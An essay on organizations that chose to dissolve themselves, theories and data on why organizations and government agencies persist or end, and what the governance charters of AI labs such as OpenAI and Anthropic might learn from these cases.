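# Organizations that dissolved themselves to serve their founding purpose, and what AI lab charters could learn from them

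## What it means for an organization to end itself

An organization that achieves its founding purpose has to decide whether to continue. Freedom to Marry, an American campaign for same-sex marriage, closed after the US Supreme Court legalized it nationwide in June 2015. "The right thing to do is shut it down," its founder, Evan Wolfson, said in WCLK's *After Supreme Court Decision, What's Next For Gay Rights Groups?* (2015). The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, which President Franklin D. Roosevelt founded in 1938 to fight polio, chose to continue. Its grants helped produce a vaccine, which was licensed in April 1955, and in July 1958 the foundation announced a new mission, preventing birth defects. It now operates as the March of Dimes.

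Freedom to Marry's ending is an example of self-dissolution, in which an organization's founders, or the people who control it, decide to end it to serve its purpose, without bankruptcy or opponents forcing them to. The polio foundation instead went through goal succession, which means adopting a new purpose after the old one has been achieved or has become irrelevant.

Several other kinds of ending, including bankruptcy, look similar from outside. In a bankruptcy, lack of money forces the organization to close, and regulators treat this separately. The Charity Commission's *How to close a charity*, the official guide for England and Wales, deals with trustees who choose to close and directs those who cannot pay their charity's debts to different rules. The distinction can be hard to draw. The 2008 recession devastated the endowment of the Paul Rapoport Foundation, whose board then chose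 to make larger grants to fewer groups and go out of business, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What to Consider When Deciding Whether to ‘Spend Down’ a Foundation’s Assets* (2018). The board was short of money but still had a choice, so this closure counts as voluntary.

A merger also ends a legal body, but another body takes over its assets and debts and usually its work. Abolition is imposed from outside, as when a legislature abolishes an agency or a court revokes a company's charter for abusing its powers. A funder can have much the same effect by withdrawing its money. In 2012 Hitachi announced without warning that it would stop supporting the Hitachi Foundation, which left the foundation four years to wind down.

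An organization that only changes its name has not ended itself. The polio foundation has had different names, but it has been one continuous organization throughout. It is harder to classify an organization that closes while much of what made it effective carries on elsewhere. When Freedom to Marry closed, many of its staff moved to a new group, Freedom for All Americans, which planned to use the same strategic playbook to win laws against discrimination. Freedom to Marry still dissolved itself, because the new group was a separate body with a different goal.

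### Reasons for closing, and ways of arranging it

People close an organization for the sake of its purpose when they have achieved that purpose, when they think the organization can no longer serve that purpose without compromising it, or when somebody promised at the start that the organization would stop. These reasons often overlap, as they did for Freedom to Marry, which had achieved its purpose and had also promised to close once it did. "Once achieved, we would shut down," Wolfson said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gay-Rights Focus Turns to Stopping Violence and Intolerance* (2015), and he thought the promise was one reason the campaign succeeded.

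Fear that an organization's purpose will be compromised can lead people to close it long before any harm is done. Ostrower (2011), in *Sunsetting*, studied four foundations that planned to close, including one given the pseudonym Pear Foundation. Its donor left no instructions about how long it should last. About ten years after he died, his widow, his children and a family adviser decided to spend all its money because they had watched other foundations drift away from their founders' intentions.

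A promise to dissolve can bind people even when they still see plenty of useful work to do. How tightly it binds them depends on its form.

The simplest way for an organization to end itself is to set a date in advance. A sunset clause in a law or founding document ends the body on a set day unless someone renews it. A limited-life foundation is a grant-making foundation with a planned end, and its spend-down is the years in which it pays out its capital as well as its income. Mary Flagler Cary, an heiress to the Standard Oil fortune, directed in her will that her trustees pay out her charitable trust within 50 years. The trust began in 1968 with about $72 million and closed years before its deadline, during Ostrower's study, for which she did interviews between 2008 and 2010. Companies incorporated in Delaware can set a date as well. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a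 corporation whose founding certificate names an end date expires on that date even if nobody files the paperwork. With a fixed date, nobody has to judge on the day whether the time has come, but somebody has to guess, perhaps decades earlier, how long the work will take. Cary apparently wanted a shorter term, but her advisers warned that it might not be enough.

A trigger is an event, other than a date, on which an organization has said it will stop or close. In 2003, the Jacobs Family Foundation in San Diego added a bylaw requiring it to dissolve when the last of a named group of family directors dies, becomes disabled or leaves the board. The directors can amend the rule by unanimous vote. They have kept it, but their working estimate of the closing date has moved from about 2020 to about 2030, partly because the neighborhood development they were financing needed longer and investments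 worth almost half the assets of the foundation's sister foundation would not pay out before 2023. A trigger can also require an organization to stop an activity without closing. In its 2018 stop-and-assist clause, OpenAI committed to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does.

Jacobs's trigger is at least easy to observe. An event such as "our work now does more harm than good" is harder to observe, and the people who must recognize it have jobs that depend on the answer. Delaware's automatic expiry does not help, because it is tied to a specified date and not to an event.

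Some organizations decide to close without having promised to do so in advance. The American Foundation for Equal Rights, which had fought California's ban on same-sex marriage in court, announced its closure about a month after the 2015 ruling. The Advocate (2015) called the news unexpected, whereas Freedom to Marry had long hinted that it would close. An organization that waits to vote can use the best information available, but its staff, donors and allies have no reason to prepare, and it breaks no promise if it never holds the vote.

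### What closing involves

Who can decide to close an organization depends on its legal form. In a Delaware company with shareholders, a majority of the whole board must first resolve to dissolve, and holders of a majority of the voting stock must then agree. The board's resolution may let the directors call off the dissolution even after the shareholders have approved it. Shareholders can dissolve the company without the board only if all those entitled to vote consent in writing. In a nonprofit corporation without voting members, a majority of the board is enough, so the directors of many charities can close them on their own.

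The Charity Commission tells trustees to settle debts first and to keep back enough for the costs of closing, such as professional advice. Dissolving Delaware companies must also provide for lawsuits already under way, and for claims nobody has yet made if the facts known to the company make such claims likely within a period of five to ten years.

Staff need a reason to stay until the work is finished and help with leaving afterward. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's 2018 guide, written by consultants, advises foundations to offer incentives to those who remain and generous severance to those who go. The Pear Foundation, which had a very small staff, adjusted its timetable to their planned retirements. The Jacobs foundations could not do that because they had more than 100 employees, and one trustee expected the staffing problem to become acute around 2025.

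An organization that closes also leaves residual tasks, such as keeping records, settling debts, handling lawsuits and continuing care. English trustees must keep a closed charity's accounts for at least six years, and they stay responsible for the decisions they made in office. A dissolved Delaware company continues as a legal body for at least three years, or longer if a case is still running, so that it can sue, answer suits and dispose of its property, "but not for the purpose of continuing the business". Other duties, such as looking after land, archives or dependent people, have no natural end. In practice, the organization has to find another institution willing to take these on before it disappears.

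### Who gets what is left

When a charity dissolves, the assets left after it pays its debts must stay in charitable use. In the United States, this is a condition of tax exemption under the federal tax rule quoted in the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2024-22* (2024). The assets must go to exempt purposes or to government for a public purpose, or a court must pass them to another organization that will best serve the original aims. An organization does not qualify if its founding documents would send the assets to members or shareholders.

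State officials enforce the principle. The California Attorney General's *Dissolution* explains that a charity cannot complete its closure until that office has waived any objection to where the assets will go, and that the charity must show that each recipient has the same or similar purposes. The Scottish regulator, OSCR, accepts purposes that are wholly charitable and close to the original, even if they don't match it exactly. A health-care foundation would probably not get approval to spend its last money on starting a radio station.

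Donors give money to a charity for a public benefit, often with tax relief, and neither the founders nor the trustees own it. According to the law firm Willans, a closing charity in England may not distribute its surplus to trustees, members or staff, so that the money still serves the purpose for which people gave it. A founder who closes a charity therefore receives no payout and loses no investment, but may lose a salary or a position.

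A dissolved company's leftover assets belong to its shareholders, who under Delaware law receive whatever remains after the company has paid or provided for all claims. Shareholders of a successful company usually have a financial reason to keep it open. A business is often worth far more running than broken up, because much of its value lies in profits it has yet to make, and shareholders who vote to dissolve give up that difference. Shareholders also receive the leftover assets, and so have the same incentive, in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose.

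Some organizations hold both charitable assets and investors' money. In October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that left a nonprofit foundation in control of a public benefit corporation. Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, valued the foundation's stake in the corporation at about $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone*. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) treats the foundation's assets as charitable and records that the company needs the foundation's written approval for any sale of material assets or any transaction that counts as a liquidation under the company's charter. If OpenAI closed, the foundation's share of the proceeds would have to stay in charitable use, while the other investors could keep theirs.

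### Why the question arises for AI labs

Several companies building the most capable AI systems began with the stated aim of making a dangerous technology turn out well. When OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit, it warned that human-level AI could do enormous damage "if built or used incorrectly". It hoped to become an institution able to put a good outcome for everyone "over its own self-interest". Anthropic, another lab, is a public benefit corporation whose certificate of incorporation commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

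Neither purpose has an obvious point of completion, so a lab is unlikely to close because it has achieved its purpose. It is more likely to dissolve itself because its leaders have come to believe its work endangers what they set out to protect. Some insiders think the labs have already reached that point. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher had resigned, and that he wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was "acting responsibly". He said Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first", on the theory that no rival would be as careful.

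When Freedom to Marry closed, the right it had fought for stayed in law. If an AI lab closed, its competitors would keep building, and its staff and customers could go to them. This is the main obstacle to applying the charitable examples to AI labs, because whether closing would serve a lab's purpose depends on what others do next, which a foundation spending its last dollar rarely has to consider.

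### The evidence and its limits

Evidence on self-dissolution comes from theory, counts and surveys, case histories, and governing documents. Theories of organizations are good at explaining why organizations persist, but they are less useful for explaining why some choose to dissolve. One of the best known concerns goal displacement, in which an organization's survival replaces its founding purpose. Since most organizations try to survive anyway, almost any history can be made to fit.

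Counts of organizations that end themselves depend heavily on what researchers include. Ostrower puts the share of American foundations that choose to end at 8 to 10 percent, but this includes foundations that only plan to close, and plans can change, as the moving date at Jacobs shows. Counts can also miss plans that foundations keep private. When Ostrower did her interviews, the Pear Foundation was seven years from its end and had not yet discussed closing with the groups it funded.

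Case histories show how a decision unfolded, but the best-documented cases tend to be the orderly ones, and the record often comes from the people who ran them. Freedom to Marry's staff spent their last months organizing archives and writing analyses of their own campaign, the Dallas Voice reported. The March of Dimes' official history describes five years of careful preparation for the move to birth defects. It leaves out that the foundation first broadened its mission too far and lost donations, volunteers and public support before it recovered, which *Marching to a Different Mission*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, describes. Ostrower's study also favors orderly cases. She chose her four foundations because they planned their endings deliberately, and she warns against generalizing from them.

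Governing documents are the best evidence of who has the power to close an AI lab, but the weakest evidence of whether anyone would use it. These documents also change. In its 2021 certificate, Anthropic promised AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", but later versions refer to "long term benefit" instead.

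## Theories of why organizations outlast their purposes

Writers were debating whether organizations should outlive their usefulness well before anyone had a theory of why so many do. They wrote about endowments, which were land or money that donors set aside, supposedly forever, to support hospitals, schools or religious houses. In *Fondation*, his 1757 article for the French *Encyclopédie*, Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot argued that even a well-meant endowment would decay because founders cannot pass on their zeal to the people who run the place after them, though they imagine they can. He wrote that a visitor entering a hospital ward for the first time feels horror and pity, while the attendants who work there every day give out food and medicine mechanically. He argued that a guaranteed income worsens the decay because staff receive it however badly they work, and that inspectors soon grow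 as idle as the people they inspect.

Needs also change. Turgot wrote that Europe was "still covered with leper hospitals", although leprosy had almost vanished. He thought such places survived because some people profited from them, reformers put off the legal formalities and the question of who should get the property, and everyone was slow to notice that the work had become pointless. He also wrote that when inflation reduced the value of a hospital's fixed income, the hospital cut sickbeds but kept supporting its chaplains.

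Turgot wanted voluntary subscriptions instead of endowments, like the one the people of Bayeux had organized to provide work for beggars who could work and alms for the rest. Subscribers can watch how their money is spent and stop paying when the need ends. He thought the state could redirect or suppress old foundations, since private bodies "ought not to exist a moment after they have ceased to be useful". He never suggested that administrators might close a foundation themselves. *How Five Centuries of Educational Philanthropy Disappeared in the French Revolution* (2017) describes how France's educational endowments were ended from outside. In the twentieth century the American retailer Julius Rosenwald revived the case against perpetual gifts in an essay and applied it to his own foundation.

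The English philosopher John Stuart Mill took a middle position, arguing in 1833 that a founder's instructions should bind for the founder's lifetime and for as long afterward as a prudent person could foresee. After that, the state could put the money to better use. He returned to the subject in 1869, when Parliament was considering reform of England's old school endowments and the politician Robert Lowe was attacking endowed schools as unfair competition for private ones. Mill, in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume V*, backed an official commission's plan to pool the endowments by district and spend them mainly on further schooling for poor children who had done well at the elementary level. The Spectator's *Mr Mill on Endowments* judged that his moderation would help the government's reform bill more than harm it.

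Mill knew that trustees could stray far from a founder's wishes while keeping an institution open. He considered Christ's Hospital one of the better-run endowed schools, yet it was founded for both sexes and was educating 1,192 boys and 18 girls. He wanted to correct the purpose and keep the fund, whereas Turgot would have preferred that there be no fund.

### Leaders whose living depends on the organization

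Turgot assumed that a useless foundation would have defenders. In *Oligarchy*, a set of extracts from his 1911 book on political parties, the sociologist Robert Michels explained where such defenders come from, even in an organization with no endowment and a democratic constitution. His main case was the German Social Democratic Party, to which he had belonged.

The process begins with size, because ten thousand members cannot meet and decide things together and so elect delegates. As the work grows more complicated, it requires legal and administrative skills, and the party starts paying people to do it full-time. In the early days of German socialism, the party's local agents kept their ordinary jobs and received at most a small, temporary grant. The professionals who replaced them had careers to protect. After some years in office a delegate "ends by regarding that office as his own property",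 and the members hesitate to remove him because nobody else knows how to do the work.

Michels reported that of the 141 students at the party's training school in Berlin in 1910–11, 52 were already established employees of the labor movement, 49 got a job in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 had to go back to manual labor. He remarked that students who did not get a post tended to be discontented with the party for educating them and then sending them back.

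Robert Michels's conclusion, "Who says organization, says oligarchy", concerns who rules an organization, not how long it lasts. But it implies that if the people who must agree to close an organization earn their living from it, they will usually find reasons to continue. A group whose leaders are unpaid, or have other jobs to return to, should close more easily than one with a professional staff. Giving the members a vote should help less than one might hope because, according to Michels, the leaders control the meetings and the information.

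Jacobin's skeptical *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) accepts that large parties have "at least a tendency" to fall under the control of their own officials, and that party work gives some of those officials upward mobility and relative affluence. A tendency allows for exceptions such as Freedom to Marry, which closed despite having a professional staff, though many of its staff had a new organization to move to.

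### Means that become ends

The leaders Michels described could know that they were protecting themselves. In 1940, the American sociologist Robert Merton described a more innocent process. A bureaucracy trains its officials to follow rules because the rules serve some purpose. After years of this, officials come to treat following the rules as the goal, and may apply a rule even when doing so defeats its purpose. Merton called this the displacement of goals.

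The American sociologist Philip Selznick showed that outside pressure can also change an organization's aims. In the 1940s he studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and promoted farming in a poor region of the South. To gain local support, the agency gave established farming interests a share in its decisions, and their aims then altered its own. Selznick later argued that people come to value an organization for itself, beyond its usefulness. They may sincerely believe that keeping it alive is the same as serving its cause.

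If Merton and Selznick are right, an old organization with settled routines and powerful allies should be the least likely to close. Money for departing staff would not be enough to change that, because nobody inside would see that it was time to leave. The organizations most likely to close would be those whose people still think of them as tools. Ostrower found that attitude among the trustees and staff of limited-life foundations. She notes that researchers seldom look for goal displacement in foundations, perhaps because it so often starts with the need to raise money or win approval, and endowed foundations have little need to do either. Yet most foundations aim from the start to be permanent, so protecting the assets can become their main concern. Her cases cannot show whether planning to close keeps people focused on the purpose or whether people who already have that focus are more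 likely to plan to close.

Peter Blau closely observed two government agencies and concluded in 1955 that Merton had made officials look too rigid. He argued that people who have mastered a task often want a harder one. When an organization achieves its aim, its members look for another, both to have something to work for and to justify its budget. This is called goal succession, and David Sills's study of the polio foundation's volunteers is the best-known case. On Blau's view, a successful organization with able, confident staff is unlikely to close, because such people are best placed to find it more work.

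Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016), in *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, tested whether changing its mission helps an organization survive. They studied 142 independent US federal agencies between 1933 and 2011, counting every purpose that an agency added to or dropped from its yearly description in an official manual. Forty-two agencies never changed their mission, while 13 changed it at least 20 times. Overall, changing the mission made no significant difference to survival.

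Agencies that rewrote their mission in the year before Congress passed a law affecting them were about seven times as likely to be terminated as agencies that had not. Agencies that rewrote it two years after such a law had roughly an eighth of the usual risk of termination. Boin and colleagues suggest that an unprompted change attracts attention and makes politicians suspect a problem. But the agencies that changed early may already have been in trouble, since leaders who expect trouble have a reason to rewrite the mission, and the study did not measure each agency's political support. It also measured only survival, so an agency that survived without being useful counts as a success.

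### Which movements disappear, and which failures do not

Michels wrote as if every movement were heading the same way. Garner and Zald (2012) recall in *Now We Are Almost Fifty!* that Mayer Zald and the five students in his 1963 seminar kept discussing movements that had developed differently. Depending on conditions, organizations had vanished, declined, grown, split, merged, or become more radical or more democratic. Garner, then named Roberta Ash, was one of the students, and her final exam answer became the start of a joint article with Zald.

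In a 1966 article, Zald and Ash proposed that a movement organization with a specific goal is more likely to disappear after winning than one with a broad goal, because its supporters can tell that it has won. They also expected organizations set up by other organizations to disappear more often than those with supporters of their own. In their account, members who joined for the cause will leave once they have achieved it, unless they also come for the friendship. Organizations that demand a lot from their members tend to find new goals, while less demanding ones tend to fade. Zald and Ash thought Michels's pattern was most likely where a movement was becalmed, with enough support to keep going but little prospect of success.

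Freedom to Marry fits the proposition about specific goals well, because a single court ruling could grant everything it wanted. A campaign "for equality" would have found it much harder to declare its work finished.

Failing organizations can last as long as successful ones, though economists had long supposed that efficient organizations push out inefficient ones. In their 1989 book *Permanently Failing Organizations*, Meyer and Zucker separated how well an organization performs from how long it lasts, and found many that did badly for years without closing. They argued that owners want results, while employees, suppliers, customers and the surrounding town depend on the organization's existence and may prefer a failing organization to none. These interests agree while results are good. When results fall, the owners would rather take their money elsewhere, but if the people who depend on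 the organization have enough power to stop them, it survives without recovering.

A failing organization can be expected to close when the people who control it benefit only from its results, or when those who depend on it have somewhere else to go. By that reasoning, charities are especially prone to permanent failure, because they have no owners who stand to lose money. When a charity does its work badly, the people it was meant to help usually lose the most, and they rarely sit on its board.

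### Keeping a promise to close

These theories place the problem at the moment an organization decides whether to close, but its founders promise to close much earlier. When they make the promise, there may be no staff to dismiss and no reputation to give up, so they sacrifice almost nothing by making it. When the time comes to keep it, whoever is then in charge faces immediate losses. They may be new people, or the founders themselves, who now depend on their salaries. Economists call such a plan time-inconsistent, meaning that it is the best plan when someone makes it, but that person, or a successor, will prefer something else when the time comes to carry it out.

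Suppose, using invented numbers, that continuing does 10 units more harm to an organization's purpose than closing would. The controllers care about the purpose but give that harm only half weight, so it counts as 5 to them. Staying in business is worth 6 to them in salary, standing and interesting work, so they continue. If someone has already funded their next jobs, they have less to lose by closing. The gain from staying falls to 4, and they close.

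In general, the controllers close when

*w × H > B*

where *H* is the harm of continuing, *w* is the weight they give it, and *B* is what they gain by staying. Paying for the next job lowers *B*. So does a public promise, if breaking it would embarrass them: a loss of reputation worth 2 would also bring 6 down to 4. Handing the decision to people who care more about the purpose raises *w*. At a weight of 0.7 the harm counts as 7, and the controllers close even though they still gain 6 by staying.

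Doubt about the harm, by contrast, makes the controllers more likely to continue. If they think there is only a 70 percent chance that the harm is real, the expected harm is 7, which they count as 3.5. That is less than 4, so they continue even with their next jobs paid for. After years inside the organization, they may also sincerely underestimate that chance. Michels's account is about *B*, while Merton's and Selznick's are more about how people come to misjudge *H*.

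The money for paying people to leave has to be set aside somewhere safe beforehand, because an organization that no longer exists cannot pay severance. If the payment is too generous, *B* becomes negative and the controllers have a reason to close an organization that is still doing good.

If nobody can easily move a fixed end date, the controllers no longer make the comparison, and the date can affect behavior long before it arrives. One trustee told Ostrower that "the prospect of a hanging does concentrate the mind," and a trustee of the Cary Trust said that having a date made them think in terms of work they could complete. Among the federal agencies that Boin and colleagues studied, those that began with a stated limit, such as a sunset clause, a fixed budget or a specific goal, were at least two and a half times as likely as the others to end in any given year. Some of that difference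 must come from which agencies were given limits, since legislators put limits on bodies they already expect to be temporary.

### Good reasons to continue

Herbert Kaufman's study of US government agencies in the 1970s made their persistence a standard research question. Some organizations should outlast their original purpose, so survival does not by itself show that an organization's leaders lacked the courage to close it.

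An established organization has people who know how to work together and outsiders who trust it. A new one has to build both, often while the problem it was set up to solve is getting worse. Organizational ecologists, sociologists whose work Boin and colleagues review, hold that customers, funders and politicians value an organization for being reliable and accountable, and that stability produces these qualities. But they also doubt that an old organization can remake itself successfully, and think new kinds of organization mostly arise through new foundings. Their work therefore supports continuing an organization when its next task calls for the same skills and relationships as the last one, but offers much less support for keeping the name and replacing everything else.

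A defeated problem can also come back. Turgot's leper hospitals were a waste if leprosy had gone for good, but he could not be certain of that, and his subscribers would have had to start again from nothing if it returned. Whether to keep some capacity depends on how likely the problem is to return. Suppose, for illustration, that keeping a small expert team costs 1 unit a year and rebuilding one would cost 30. If the chance of the problem returning is 2 percent a year, the expected annual cost of having no team is 0.6, so closing is cheaper. At 5 percent it is 1.5, and the team is worth keeping. Even then, the argument justifies only a small team, not the whole organization at the size it reached while fighting the problem.

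Lastly, adopting a new purpose may do more good than closing. Mill thought endowments should support work that nobody could sell, such as the study of ancient languages and the speculative research behind the greatest advances in science. Money for such work is scarce, and an existing fund can supply it. If a donor would otherwise have spent the money privately, or the law would send it to a less useful cause, dissolving the organization out of respect for its original purpose could do more harm than changing that purpose.

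The weakness of all these reasons is that any board can give them at any time. People who wanted only to keep their jobs would also say that their experience is irreplaceable or that the old danger might return.

### Telling harmful persistence from useful adaptation

An organization's spending is better evidence than its age or stated mission of whether survival has become its goal. Turgot's hospital with chaplains and fewer beds, and Mill's school with 18 girls, had both kept their founders' purposes on paper. If an organization's income falls and it protects salaries and buildings while cutting what it does for other people, survival has probably become the goal. To check this, a researcher would need accounts from before and after the change of purpose that separate the two kinds of spending.

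How the controllers chose the new purpose also matters. Self-interested controllers will favor one that suits their existing staff and fundraising methods. Controllers who care about results will sometimes pick one that requires them to shrink the organization, dismiss people or give up a reliable source of income. Minutes and internal memos can show whether the board seriously considered closing, or giving its money to an organization already doing the proposed work, and whether anyone without a job at stake took part in the decision.

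Supporters who are free to leave can supply further evidence that an organization's new work is useful. An organization applies something like Turgot's subscription test when it tells its donors plainly that the old goal is finished and asks them to give again for the new one. Their donations are only moderate evidence, because they may give out of habit or loyalty to a familiar name. The evidence would be stronger if people who had never supported the old cause also gave to the new one.

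The most direct test would be to compare the organization's results under its new purpose with those of others in the same field that have similar funding. If newer groups do the work better, the old organization's experience was not worth the money spent to preserve it. But closing would have been a loss if they do it worse, even if the board kept it open for selfish reasons.

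## How often agencies end and how many foundations plan to

Theorists have mostly tried to explain why organizations persist. Much of the research on how often they persist comes from political scientists, who have counted government agencies because governments publish lists that anyone can compare from one year to the next.

Herbert Kaufman started this research with his 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* He listed 175 agencies that existed within US executive departments in 1923 and checked which still existed in 1973. Only 27, or 15 percent, had ended.

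Kaufman gave several reasons to expect agencies to last. Many rest on a statute, which only Congress can repeal, and the congressional committees that oversee an agency tend to protect it. Budget officials usually take last year's figure as given and argue about the increase, so an agency seldom has to justify its existence. The cabinet secretaries who nominally run agencies often have little control over them. An agency's officials, the people it serves and its staff's professional associations will all fight for it. But he also thought agencies were in danger from competition for budgets, and from opponents who had failed to prevent their creation and were waiting for another chance.

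His method favored agencies that survived. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, quote his admission that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity". An agency that opened in 1930 and closed in 1950 would appear on neither of his lists. He also studied only agencies inside executive departments, which may be less likely to be closed than independent ones.

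### Counting every agency since 1946

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, raised both objections and made a fuller count. He traced every agency that began between 1946 and 1997, except advisory commissions, bodies shared with other countries, and educational and research institutions. His source was the *United States Government Manual*, an official handbook with an appendix that lists the agencies ended since 1933.

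By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 agencies Lewis studied had ended. Lewis gives this as 62 percent, and later reviews repeat the figure, but 251 is 59 percent of 426. *Bureaucratic Deaths*, the Wilson Quarterly's short summary of the article, gives the correct percentage.

The gap between Lewis and Kaufman is wider than their totals of 59 percent and 15 percent suggest, because many of Lewis's agencies existed for only part of the period. Lewis's agencies lasted a combined 6,550 years, so their average chance of ending in any one year was about 3.8 percent. Kaufman's figures work out to about a third of 1 percent a year. Part of the difference is real, since Kaufman's agencies were older and sat inside departments, and part arises because he missed short-lived agencies.

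Lewis also wanted to know what puts an agency at risk. He studied the hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then, and modeled it as

*h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)*

Here *h₀(t)* is the ordinary risk for an agency of age *t*, each *x* is a fact about the agency or about politics that year, and each *b* measures how much that fact matters. The value of *b* was 0.52 for having a president from a different party than the president in office when the agency began. Since *e* to the power 0.52 is about 1.7, having such a president raised the risk by about two-thirds. If one party had held both the presidency and Congress when the agency began, and the other party now held both, the risk more than tripled.

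An agency's design also affected its survival. Agencies established by statute were about half as likely to end in a given year as those set up by order of a president or department head. Agencies designed to be temporary had nearly four times the risk of ending that others had. War multiplied the risk by about two and a half, because presidents rearrange the government when they mobilize.

### When a new name counts as an ending

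These results depend on what a researcher counts as an ending. Lewis counted an agency as ended if its name, location and functions all changed, even when its staff carried on with some of the old work. He excluded agencies that only changed their name or moved whole into a larger agency. He therefore counted the National Biological Service, although most of its people and functions went to the US Geological Survey when a Republican Congress abolished it in 1995. The Council on Economic Policy began in 1973, and the Economic Policy Board absorbed it a year later.

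Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations*, reviewed twelve studies of central government bodies and found that the share that ended ranged from 37 to 75 percent. They attribute part of that range to researchers defining an ending differently. Those who study how politicians control the state tend to treat any restructuring, even a new name, as the end of one body and the start of another. Those who study organizations as institutions count a body as ended only if it has disappeared, and treat any other change as adaptation. When the Dutch government renamed its air traffic service in 1998, replacing the word for "security" with one for "control", the service carried on, so only the first group could record an ending.

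How often government agencies end depends on whether replacement by a new body counts as an ending. *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?* (Glor, 2013) reports that B. Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood recorded 2,245 organizational changes in the US federal government between 1933 and 1982. Of these, 14 percent were outright terminations and 49 percent were successions, in which a new body took over from an old one. Glor counts both as deaths, for a total of 1,414, but only about 22 percent of those were terminations.

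Norway's ministries are a more extreme case. Glor used a national database to count 24 endings between 1947 and 2010. Fifteen were complex reorganizations, and eight were mergers, splits or absorptions. In the remaining case, the government simply disbanded the ministry.

A third example is the Province of Canada, a British colony that had 49 departments at one time or another between 1841 and 1867. All 49 had ended by the time the colony became part of the new Dominion of Canada, a rate of 100 percent, but almost no staff left. The Dominion re-created the departments that had lasted until then, except for one that went to the provinces, and took on their entire staff.

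The share of public bodies found to have ended depends on the type of body as well as the rule for counting. Two studies of British public bodies each covered 23 years. Greasley and Hanretty counted new names and reorganizations as endings, and found that 58 percent of their bodies had ended. James and colleagues did not count a new name alone, which should have lowered their figure, but they found that 109 of 153 agencies, or 71 percent, had ended. Kuipers and colleagues still suspect that the definition James and colleagues used leans toward finding endings. It counts an agency as ended when its formal arrangements for management and accountability end, so an agency can count as ended when a ministry takes its work back.

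An organization dissolves itself only if it actually stops operating, so only the narrow counts are relevant here. The 59 and 71 percent figures don't show that organizations often dissolve themselves, because they include many bodies whose staff went on doing similar work under a different name.

### Why politicians wait before closing an agency

In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) argued against two views of how an agency's risk of being ended changes with age. Older theories held that the risk falls each year as the agency gains allies. Other theorists expected it to rise, because the coalition that creates an agency protects it at first and then breaks up.

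In their model, a politician has created an agency without knowing whether it will be competent or loyal. The politician learns mainly from rare events, such as a scandal or a public failure. Each one raises the politician's estimate of how much trouble the agency will cause. Closing the agency is expensive and practically irreversible, and the bad news may have been a fluke, so the politician waits even after closing looks slightly better than continuing. The politician closes the agency only when the estimate passes a threshold, which is higher when closing costs more.

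In the model, very few agencies end at first, because nobody has learned much about them. The risk of termination rises as evidence builds up, then falls once most of the bad agencies have gone and the rest have good records. Some agencies never reach the threshold for termination and survive indefinitely.

To test this, Carpenter and Lewis used Lewis's data, mainly leaving out agencies designed to be temporary. Of the 398 that remained, 227 had ended, or 57 percent, so temporary bodies explain very little of the high total. The yearly risk started low, peaked about five years after an agency began, and then mostly declined. They also fitted a curve that allows for either a steady fall or a rise followed by a fall:

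*h(t) = p θ (θt)^(p−1) / (1 + (θt)^p)*

The number *θ* sets the time scale and *p* sets the shape. The risk falls from the beginning if *p* is 1 or less, and otherwise starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls. Their estimate corresponds to a *p* of about 1.35, and they could reject the possibility that the risk only falls. Their models somewhat overestimated the risk for young agencies and underestimated it for old ones.

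They also found that agencies were less likely to end when the federal deficit was large. This is surprising, because politicians nearly always justify closing an agency as a way to save money. Carpenter and Lewis explain that closing an agency initially costs money for severance pay, relocation help and concessions to the agency's supporters, while its duties often pass to another body that also needs funding. The finding is uncertain, because a later study by Park, included in a review by Kuipers and colleagues, found no significant effect of budget pressure.

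The argument about waiting applies to boards as well as politicians. A board that cares only about its organization's purpose still has a reason to delay closing if it is unsure that the work does harm and could never rebuild the organization. Delay is therefore weak evidence of self-interest. But a self-interested board can use the same argument to justify waiting indefinitely for more evidence.

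James and colleagues found that British agencies that missed their published targets were at no greater risk of termination. Carpenter and Lewis predicted that closures would follow soon after visible failures but did not test this, and the British study comes close to doing so. Although targets may be poor measures of whether an agency is worth having, and a minister may respond to a bad year by replacing the chief executive, the result counts against any simple view that politicians close agencies when they learn that the agencies perform badly.

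### Agencies that their own founders ended

A change of party only partly explains why agencies end. Boin and colleagues studied the 63 federal bodies created from 1933 to 1936 as part of the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's program against the Depression. By 2007 only 16 were left. Most either ended early or lasted a long time, with 30 percent surviving five years or less and 32 percent at least fifty.

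Of the New Deal bodies that disappeared, 83 percent ended while Roosevelt's own party, the Democrats, held both the presidency and Congress. In Lewis's larger group, the comparable share was 45 percent. Ronald Reagan's administration, which had promised to cut back bureaucracy, abolished none of the remaining New Deal bodies.

Some of these endings may come close to self-dissolution, because the people who ended the bodies belonged to the party that had founded them and, in the early years, were often the founders themselves. Eight of the 63 were relief organizations, which lasted about 8 years on average, compared with 31 for the rest. A relief agency that closes because the emergency is over has served its purpose. Boin and colleagues record when a body ended and which party was in power, but they don't classify the reason, and they count mergers and splits as endings. Their data therefore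 don't show whether a government closed a relief agency because people had found work or folded it into a larger department for convenience.

The 25 bodies based on a law lasted 37 years on average, and the others 23. The eleven bodies with a sunset clause lasted almost 22 years on average, only about 8 fewer than those without one, so a planned end evidently did not always come quickly. But with only eleven cases, a few bodies that Congress kept renewing could account for much of that average, and the later study of 142 independent agencies found a larger effect from built-in limits.

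### What the counts leave out

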